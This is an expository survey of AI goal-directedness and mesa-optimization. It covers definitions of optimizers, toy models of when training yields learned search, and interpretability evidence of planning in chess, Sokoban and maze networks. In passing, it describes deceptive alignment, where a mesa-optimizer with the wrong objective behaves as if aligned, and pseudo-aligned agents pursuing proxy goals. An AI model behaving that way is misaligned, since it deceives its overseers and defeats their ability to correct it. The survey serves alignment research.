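Bias is the difference between the model's average response and the correct one, and variance is how much its responses differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose two models each write a program that has to pass two tests, and every attempt fails exactly one of them. One model always fails the second test, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The other fails each test half the time, so half its error is variance and its incoherence is 0.5, although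 both models fail equally often.

They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose with longer reasoning, but this could have been because harder questions led to longer reasoning. To check, they split the attempts at each science question and software repair at the median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

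This still doesn't show that reasoning makes models incoherent, because a model that is unsure of an answer may both reason for longer and answer less consistently. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced variance, as theory predicts, but an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again.

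Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step, which they compare to trying to train a mesa-optimizer. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

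Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their results support this for the kinds of task they measured, where they believe the training objective was close to what people wanted. They warn that if developers specify the objective badly, bias could dominate as models improve.

Bias is also an imperfect sign of a goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has a misconception, not a goal of giving that answer. High variance does not rule out a goal either, since an agent can have a goal and be unreliable at achieving it. The study is evidence about how reliably models steer, but it does not identify any internal objective.

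*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, which compared what models appeared to know with how they moved through grids described in text. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs about the grid from the models' reports and internal activity. They inferred the value of each action from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to the rewards that would explain them. The models often represented relevant information about the grid and the value of actions more reliably than they acted on it. A model that takes a wrong turn may therefore have the information to take the right one, but the measurements do not show why it failed to use it.

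## Optimizer and mesa-optimizer: definitions based on internal search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score highly on an objective function represented explicitly within the system. An objective function is a rule that gives each possibility a score. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is an optimizer in this sense. A system can do well on every behavioural test of goal-directedness without comparing alternatives, and such a system would not be an optimizer under this definition.

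### The parts of the definition

The search space is the set of possibilities the system can consider, which may be outputs, plans, strategies or whole policies. A route planner, for example, searches a space of routes. The system has to generate the possibilities itself, so it is not enough that an observer could list other things it might have done. A simple thermostat could have left the heating off, but nothing in it represents that option.

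Scoring means that the system evaluates possibilities and uses the results to choose among them. It doesn't have to evaluate every possibility. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, though it evaluates only one set of weights at a time. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) treats search as a matter of degree, with a process being more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one.

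The requirement that the objective be explicitly represented is the hardest part of the definition to apply. In an ordinary program, one can point to the lines that compute the score, but a trained network might spread the same calculation over thousands of internal values, and it is unclear when that would count as explicit. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer". They expect it to be difficult to tell whether a given model is an optimizer, both for this reason and because networks are hard to interpret.

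A system can have an objective without searching. The AI researcher Abram Demski gives the example of a guided missile in *Selection vs Control* (2019). The missile may steer using a simple model of where its target is. But if it calculates its course from a formula, it doesn't compare alternatives, so it is not an optimizer under the search-based definition.

### Four test cases

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the cap's designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water. This example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Demski. Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a program's source code without running it, because one reason to ask whether a program optimizes is to decide whether it is safe to run.

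Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks do not, in general, optimize anything themselves. This case is less clear than the bottle cap, because a classifier typically scores each of, say, 1,000 labels and outputs the highest-scoring one, which looks like a very small search. The definition excludes such a classifier only if "objective" means more than the network's confidence in each label.

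A traditional chess engine meets every part of the definition of an optimizer. It generates sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best result it can force. It is not a mesa-optimizer, because its programmers wrote the search.

Suppose a network has learned thousands of rules of thumb, such as recapturing a lost piece, and uses them to choose a move in each position without looking ahead. It might beat most human players, but it is not an optimizer under this definition because it does not compare moves by their consequences. The engine would still count as an optimizer and the network would not, even if they played identical moves in a thousand games.

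### Base objective, mesa-objective and behavioural objective

Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer is one level above a training procedure and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer is one level below. The term replaced "optimization daemon", which they thought made the phenomenon sound too human. A mesa-optimizer is the network itself, if it runs an optimization algorithm, rather than a second agent hidden inside it.

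When training produces a mesa-optimizer, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer, usually gradient descent, selects the network's weights according to the base objective. The mesa-optimizer selects outputs according to its mesa-objective. If we assume that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own standard, we can write the relationship as:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

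Here θ stands for the weights, π for a policy, and E for an average over the situations that may arise. "Argmax" means the choice that makes the following quantity largest. The first line contains the network's policy but not its mesa-objective, so training cannot distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy.

A system's behavioural objective is the objective it appears to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues define it more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. Every system has a behavioural objective, if only the trivial one of doing whatever it does, but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective.

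Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives the agent 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. During training, this is equivalent to giving it 1 for reaching something red. The engineers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. It may go to the blue doors, go to the red objects, or wander without reaching either.

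Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective still agrees with the base objective in the new mazes, and pseudo-aligned if the two agreed only on the training mazes. An agent that skilfully finds its way to red objects has kept its abilities but uses them for the wrong purpose.

Inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the engineers intended. Suppose the engineers wanted the agent to leave the building, and some of the doors open into cupboards. An agent that aims for doors of any colour has no inner alignment problem, but it will still walk into cupboards because the engineers rewarded it for reaching doors instead of for leaving the building.

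Going to the red objects doesn't show that the agent has a mesa-objective, because a learned heuristic such as "move towards red" could produce the same behaviour in simple mazes. An agent that used this heuristic would have a misleading behavioural objective but no inner alignment problem in the strict 2019 sense.

The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate other forms of pseudo-alignment. One robot ranks plans by how many times it would sweep a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but will scatter the dust and sweep again if it gets the chance. Another maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner and eventually empties a plant pot. A third minimizes the amount of stuff in existence, and cleans only because it mistakenly believes that this destroys the dirt, so it would stop if it learned the truth. Hubinger and colleagues are most worried about deceptive alignment, in which a capable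 mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one.

### Why training might produce a search

Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, don't need search. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so training doesn't favor anything more complicated. Chess and Go have far too many positions for a network to memorize a good move for each. In 2019, the strongest programs for these games used a hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues thought that if a network could learn to play chess well without hand-written search, it would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

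Their reason is that search adapts to the situation. Without search, training has to find heuristics that work in every situation the network might encounter. A network that searches only has to find a good action for its current situation, which is a large advantage if most situations are new.

The second reason is compression. Suppose training uses a single maze with 1,000 junctions, each offering two ways to go. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, but a program that searches for a route is the same length however long the maze is. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even from one maze. However, the rule of following the right-hand wall is shorter still, so such a process might produce that rule instead. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the compression argument. It concedes that nobody knows what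 kind of program gradient descent favours in realistic environments, but maintains that such programs are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe.

Several features of training could bias a network towards simplicity. Engineers sometimes penalize large weights or make different parts of a network share weights. Networks also tend to fit simple functions even without these measures, and a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently. Evolution faced an additional pressure towards simplicity because it selected DNA, which has to specify a whole brain with relatively little information. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, without this bottleneck, so the analogy between evolution producing brains and training producing mesa-optimizers is weaker here.

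The paper also suggests that training a network to predict people could lead it to search. People often plan, and a network that can model their planning may be able to reuse the same computation to make its own plans. This could apply to any network trained on data that people produced. Memory might also help a network search, since storing intermediate results gives it more time to finish.

### What counts against it

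Search takes time, so a training process that penalizes slow computation should favour heuristics worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Demski had expected such a circuit to store the results of a search in compressed form instead of running the search. But another researcher had already constructed a counterexample, in which the smallest circuit simulates an agent that presumably searches.

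A time penalty might also make any mesa-optimizer that does arise less well aligned. Pursuing something that usually goes along with the base objective is quicker than working out the connection each time, so training that rewards speed could favour a mesa-optimizer that pursues such substitutes. The paper's example is a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

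Gradient descent may also have trouble reaching a network that searches. It moves in small steps, so it needs a path of nearly steady improvement from the initial network, but part of a search algorithm may be useless without the rest. For example, a network that generates candidate moves but can't score them plays no better than before, so training does little to preserve the move generator while the scoring component develops.

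Engineers can also reduce the need for learned search by building search into the system, as they did for chess and Go. Or they could train many narrow systems instead of a single general one, since each would face less varied situations.

### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to make the argument about varied tasks more precise. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities, so ten bits narrow 1,024 possibilities to one.

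Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization in total. It costs f(x) of these to give the network the ability to do x bits of search in any situation. Training spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning the network's policy directly, and has to divide them among the N situations. The x bits of search don't have to be divided, because the network can use all of them in whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets (P − f(x))/N bits from tuning and x bits from search. The model assumes that training picks the value of x that makes the total largest:

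x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x]

One more bit of search adds 1 to the total in each situation and subtracts f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the amount of training that extra bit requires. Adding search therefore raises the total until the amount of search reaches x*, where f′(x*) = N. If each further bit requires more training than the last, a larger N leads to more search.

As an illustration, let P = 1000 and f(x) = x². Then f′(x) = 2x, so x* = N/2.

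| Situations (N) | Search per situation (x*) | Cost of building the search | Tuning per situation | Total | Share from search | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 5% | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 15 | 35 | 57% | 25 |

Search makes little difference with ten situations. With forty, it supplies most of the total optimization, and a network that can search gets 40% more optimization per situation than one that can't. Above about 63 situations, training would devote its entire budget to search.

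The result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. If the forty situations fell into ten groups of four, each needing only one policy, N would be 10, and the share from search would drop back to 5%. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels of detail.

The cost function matters just as much. With f(x) = x², a tiny amount of search uses almost none of the bits available in training. But suppose that training has to spend 400 bits before search works at all, and x² bits after that. With ten situations, adding 5 bits of search would reduce the total from 100 to 62.5. With forty, 20 bits of search would give a total of 25, the same as no search. Search would be worthwhile only with more than forty situations. Even then, training might not produce it,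 because the model assumes that training finds the best x, whereas gradient descent might never get past the initial 400 bits.

The model also assumes that f(x) does not depend on N, which is reasonable if one search algorithm works everywhere. It further assumes that a bit from search is worth the same as a bit from tuning, and that the network has enough computing power to carry out the search. Even in a varied environment, more training can shift the balance back towards heuristics. If P rises to 10,000 and N stays at 40, x* does not change and search still contributes 20 bits in each situation, but tuning now contributes 240, so the share from search falls from 57% to 8%.

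### The assumption that search gives coherent objectives

Even if training produces a search, the argument for danger must still connect that search to a coherent but unsafe objective. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they ultimately worry about optimization towards such an objective. They consider it reasonable to assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but in the same footnote they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

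A system can search internally for the best plan and still make no lasting progress toward any objective. Suppose a robot scores plans by tidiness when it faces a desk, and by the number of books within reach when it faces a shelf. At the desk, it searches for the best way to clear the surface and puts the books on the shelf. At the shelf, it searches for the best way to bring the books within reach and carries them back to the desk. Each plan comes from a real search with an explicit objective, but the robot keeps moving the same books back and forth.

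Search may not be necessary either. The guided missile uses a formula to steer reliably towards its target, and a plant grows towards the light without comparing possible shapes. Some researchers object that even people do not fit the 2019 definition.

Much of the paper's argument therefore depends on the footnote. Evidence that a network searches would show that it has a mesa-objective in that search, but not that it uses the same objective in every situation. Shah made a similar assumption in expecting an agent that explicitly represents and maximizes a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. But Shah's agent has one function for all its choices, whereas a network could contain several searches that score plans differently.

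### Optimization power in bits

The bits in the toy model come from an earlier idea of Yudkowsky's. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimization by how small a target a process hits, given a ranking of the possible outcomes:

optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and only four are at least as good as the actual one, the process has exerted log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits of optimization. The definition doesn't require a search, but it does require a baseline, meaning the probabilities the outcomes would have had without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) takes this to be what we would expect either if we did nothing or from some default action.

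Yudkowsky adds a condition to exclude trivial cases. Calling something an optimizer is useful when we can predict the result but not the steps that lead to it. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to say that it is trying to, because "it always comes up heads" is a simpler description. The condition depends on the observer, as Yudkowsky accepts, because a powerful enough mind could predict a human being mechanically.

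Filan objects that a program shouldn't stop being an optimizer just because someone has its source code and can calculate what it will do. He also offers his liver as a counterexample, which is harder to dismiss than the bottle cap. If his liver worked very differently, he couldn't earn money, and it is hard to think of anything a liver could do that would make his bank balance much higher. The liver is also too complicated for a short mechanical description, but it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing his bank balance. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed a definition based on a system's mechanism that avoids such counterexamples.

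Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the measure ignores effort. A machine whose only goal is to stop a coin from coming up heads can exert at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a vast power station to keep checking that the coin is gone. A few lines of code that print ten million identical digits, all 0s or all 1s, exert 9,999,999 bits, because only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings count as success. Producing a pleasant song of the same length would score lower, because many more strings would count. Yudkowsky replied that printing identical digits seems easy only because people immediately see a short program that does it, and that someone who could only test strings at random would find it harder than producing the song.

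### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The definition applies to the system as a whole and doesn't require dividing it into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes.

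One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts with an estimate *x* of 1 and repeatedly changes it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 halfway through, the program still arrives at about 1.414. But an estimate of −1 would lead it to −1.414 instead. Flint calls the set of starting points from which a system reaches its target the basin of attraction, and notes that every basin has an edge.

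A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts as an optimizing system, although a weak one. It recovers if someone pushes it a little way up the slope, but not if someone builds a barrier in its path. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Adding the robot makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance but also fragile in new ways, since changing a few values in the robot's memory could disable it or give it a different target.

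Flint classifies a growing tree as an optimizing system because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, and may even regrow from the stump. A capped bottle of water does not qualify. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, but nothing would bring back a drop that got out. Flint rejects the question of whether a liver is an optimizer. A person working to make money is part of an optimizing system, but there may be no fact about which organ is doing the optimizing.

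One critic replied that whether the bottle cap counts as an optimizer depends on which starting configurations we choose, and that the definition gives no rule for choosing them. This is a fair criticism, although the test of disturbing the system does limit the choice. A commenter on Filan's post draws the line differently, imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms that would stay on the bottle through attacks that would remove an ordinary cap. On this view, the cap is an optimizer because it would stay on in a wider range of circumstances.

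### Selection and control

Demski argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process, selection and control. A selection process, such as a program that searches for good network weights, can try any of the possibilities, get feedback on each, and start again. Only its final output matters. A control process acts in the world and gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows only one path, and each turn affects which options remain.

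Measuring optimization in bits works well for selection, because the possibilities and their scores are given. For control, someone has to decide what else could have happened and what the system was aiming at. Demski thinks both concepts are useful, and questions Hubinger and colleagues' decision to restrict the word "optimizer" to selection.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, since every move counts in a real game, but it chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones. The selection can only be as good as the program's model of the game, while the program's success as a controller depends on what happens in the real game. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) draws a related distinction using the example of searching a pile of rocks. One can compare the rocks directly on a balance, or weigh them all, enter the results in a spreadsheet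 and search that. The second method can fail in additional ways, such as through a badly calibrated scale or a corrupted file.

Demski considers the boundary between selection and control imprecise. Someone choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts can return to any machine at any time, which resembles selection. But every trial costs money, so he classifies the problem as control. He also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

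In 2020, Demski applied the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher is a network that has learned to search, and a mesa-controller steers towards something by other means. Demski suggested that mesa-controllers could still be worrying even though they needn't plan using a model of the world, and pointed to an experiment in which agents kept improving at a task after training had fixed their weights. In each episode, an agent faced new slot machines. It learned to try them out and then stick with the best one, keeping track of the results in its internal activity.

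A critic replied that this was unsurprising, since any good policy for the task has to respond to what the agent observes, and that it was not evidence of search. Demski agreed that such cases form a spectrum. If rain in some town always lasts two days, a network can learn that rule in training. If the pattern keeps changing, the network has to infer the current pattern from recent days, so its predictions improve as it sees more of them. At some point, a general method for learning patterns may be simpler than a separate rule for each one. The network could then adapt to new situations without necessarily scoring alternatives.

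Another researcher doubted that the term "mesa-controller" added anything to "competent policy". They proposed that people use "competent policy" and say whether they mean one that implements search, learning, both or neither.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge distinguishes direct from amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer works out a solution when it is given a problem, as a chess engine does when it searches a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function from problems to solutions in advance. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the training computation is spread over many uses.

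With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to its problem, while an amortized optimizer makes the best possible prediction from its training data, which may not contain the best solution. A chess engine with enough computing power needs only the rules, while a network that learns from examples may need millions of games. Many systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, for example, searched for moves using learned networks to suggest promising ones and evaluate positions. Millidge thinks people also do both, acting from habit in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and important enough.

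In these terms, the question of mesa-optimization is whether training an amortized optimizer can produce a direct optimizer inside it. Millidge suspected this would be difficult within a single pass through a network, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and tree search needs repetition and branching. One commenter objected that nobody knows which architectures direct optimization requires. Millidge noted that a language model feeds its output back in as input, so a search could extend over many passes. He described step-by-step reasoning in text as a basic form of planning.

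Millidge expects amortized systems to be safer because they should mostly stay close to behaviour they learned in training. The mouse that kept running to the upper right corner is a reason for caution, because it failed by staying close to what it had learned.

### Disagreements over the same system

The table below applies four of the definitions to the same systems. "Inferred" marks a verdict that follows from a definition but that its author did not state.

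| System | Hubinger and colleagues | Flint | Demski | Millidge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Not an optimizer | Not an optimizing system | No meaningful sensors or means of acting | Does not apply (inferred) |
| Growing tree | Not an optimizer | Optimizing system | Control | Does not apply (inferred) |
| Image classifier | Not an optimizer | Not an optimizing system | Not control, since it takes no series of actions (inferred) | Amortized |
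| Chess engine with tree search | Optimizer | Optimizing system, together with the game (inferred) | Control that uses selection | Direct |
| Chess network of learned heuristics | Not an optimizer | Optimizing system, together with the game (inferred) | Control without selection (inferred) | Amortized |

The definitions disagree most clearly about the tree and the heuristic chess network. Suppose the network and the engine both win against opponents so strong that random moves would do as well only once in a million games. Yudkowsky's measure gives each about 20 bits. Flint's definition also classifies them the same way, because each tends to reach a winning position from many starting points and recovers from unexpected moves by the opponent. Only the definitions that refer to a system's internals, or to when it does its work, distinguish the two.

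The best definition depends on what someone wants to predict. To predict who will win, it is enough to know that both players reliably steer towards checkmate. To predict what they will do if the rules change, it helps to know that the engine can search under the new rules as soon as a programmer enters them, while the network has only heuristics suited to the old ones. Demski similarly concludes that a misaligned AI that steers powerfully without searching could still cause severe harm, but not by explicitly planning to behave well until it can turn on people.

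## Evidence of search and planning inside trained networks

Researchers have to examine a network's internal computation to find out whether it searches or relies on learned heuristics. They have done this for networks that play chess, solve box-pushing puzzles, navigate mazes and write rhymes. Several of these networks represent actions they have not yet taken, and their behaviour changes when researchers edit those representations. There is less evidence that the networks compare plans, and less still that they do so using an objective separate from the rest of the computation.

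### What would count as evidence

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) counts an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. By these definitions, a network could have a plan, and even improve it step by step, without searching.

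The 2019 definition of an optimizer also requires an explicit objective. One way to test for this is to change only the objective. Suppose a navigation program lists three routes to the airport, works out how long each takes and picks the fastest. If an engineer replaces the travel times with tolls, the program will consider the same three routes and pick the cheapest. Another program might take a motorway wherever it can. It also tends to find fast routes, but the bias toward speed is part of how it builds them, and there is no score to replace.

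Researchers use two main tools to look for search and planning. The first is a probe, a small model trained to predict something, such as a future move, from the network's internal values. The second is activation patching, in which researchers run the network on two different inputs, copy some of the internal values from one run into the other, and see how the output changes.

A successful probe is weak evidence of planning by itself. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict much of the model's future output, although the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use. Evidence of planning therefore has to include interventions that change the network's behavior in the way the hypothesis predicts.

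### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network processes a position once, in 15 layers, and gives a probability for every legal move. Even so, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to find where it stores information about a move.

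The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't foresee the rook move. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent something about h4 before making that move.

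To test this, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker version's. They then copied internal values from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the values for the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

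They also found a path by which this information reaches the decision. The network's attention heads move information between squares, and one head in a late layer often carries it from the landing square of the player's second move back to that of the first. A single number controls this transfer. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower. Setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could also read the player's second move from the internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

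Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the second move's landing square, so the network could still represent the move but not what the piece would do from there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, this too had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower.

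These experiments are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which one might call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that a network compares alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the landing square of the second move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if it compared the two lines. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move, although the probe's accuracy at that distance was low.

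Cruz concedes that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, a network could have learned to recognize two kinds of attack, rate the strength of each, and play the stronger one. Disrupting one attack would then make the network favour the other, even if it never predicted the position either would lead to.

### A solution that the network finds but does not play

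Even when a network looks ahead, something else may determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the values at each layer of the same chess network into move probabilities, to see which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In almost half of these puzzles, the correct line ended in checkmate.

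The researchers repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, which the network had got wrong, and found that look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles the network solved. The two sets differed in the kind of move required. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the failed puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers adjusted the values in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

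The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network had chosen. So the network can evaluate positions, but its choice of move doesn't always follow that evaluation.

The base objective does not explain the mistakes either. The network was trained to imitate the choices of a tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its effort went to the correct move. The network would therefore have been penalized for its answers if the puzzles had come up in training. Most likely, it learned a preference for safety that usually helps but overrides its look-ahead in unusual positions. Predictions of the network's moves based on its look-ahead alone would therefore be wrong for thousands of puzzles.

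### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Several teams have studied a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, meaning that it applies the same layers several times before each move and carries internal values over from one move to the next. Its designers trained it only with rewards and gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning routine. Yet it solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move, as a planner would.

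Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

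They then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added patterns from the probes to the network's internal values to mark squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and to mark the start of the long route with the matching direction. The table shows how often this made the network solve the level by the long route, depending on which of its three layers they edited.

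| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Player pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence for the first and third of their conditions, forming plans and acting on them. The evidence for evaluating plans is weaker. It consists of examples of routes changing, and a rule that erases any arrow pointing into a wall could produce some of the same changes without predicting how good a plan is.

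Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar network on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The network sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. It seems to have learned to stall while it planned, since its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start also removed about three quarters of the early circles.

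Even so, they tentatively concluded that the network did not search. They couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was, or a mechanism for choosing between plans. The benefit of extra time also did not correlate with the number of positions that a standard search algorithm had to examine.

An overlapping team later reached a different conclusion by studying the network's weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that many of its channels, which are grids of internal values, stand for a direction of movement. A high value in the "right" channel at some square means that a box there will move right. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The plans develop as follows:

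1. Some weights detect boxes and targets and place the first arrows beside them.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can take its place.
4. Where two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

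In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both paths appeared at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. They also strengthened the weights that extend paths, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

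The network thus represents alternatives at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them, which the earlier study did not find. The researchers conclude that it is a mesa-optimizer and that its path values act somewhat like estimates of how good each action is. This is the strongest case for learned search among these networks, but the objective remains hard to separate from the search. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, so an explicit copy of it would score longer paths lower. The path values include no such penalty. The network still tends to take the shorter path, because that path reaches the box sooner and suppresses the other.

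The network's preference for short paths is therefore like the second navigation program's preference for speed. Reversing it requires interfering with how the paths grow, which is how the researchers made the network take the longer of two paths. The targets are a more promising candidate for an explicit objective because they have their own channels. Researchers could write a false target into those channels and see whether the same machinery draws paths to it.

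### A maze network with a target that can be edited

Mini and colleagues had already redirected the mouse by editing a single internal value. The mouse's target is therefore partly separable from the mechanism that moves the mouse towards it, but they did not find the network comparing routes.

They also found that no single target explained the mouse's behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes, the mouse reached a junction between the path to the cheese and the path to the upper right corner. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice depended partly on the layout. One of these was the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. Straight-line distance through walls should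 matter little to a system that compares routes, so the result fits an attraction that grows stronger when the cheese looks close.

Further edits also suggested several separate influences on the mouse's behavior. The researchers recorded how the network's internal values changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse more likely to go there. Adding a corresponding difference for the corner strengthened the corner's pull, but subtracting it did not weaken that pull. Applying the two successful edits together produced both effects. If a single internal variable traded cheese against the corner, changing it in either direction should have affected the mouse's behavior.

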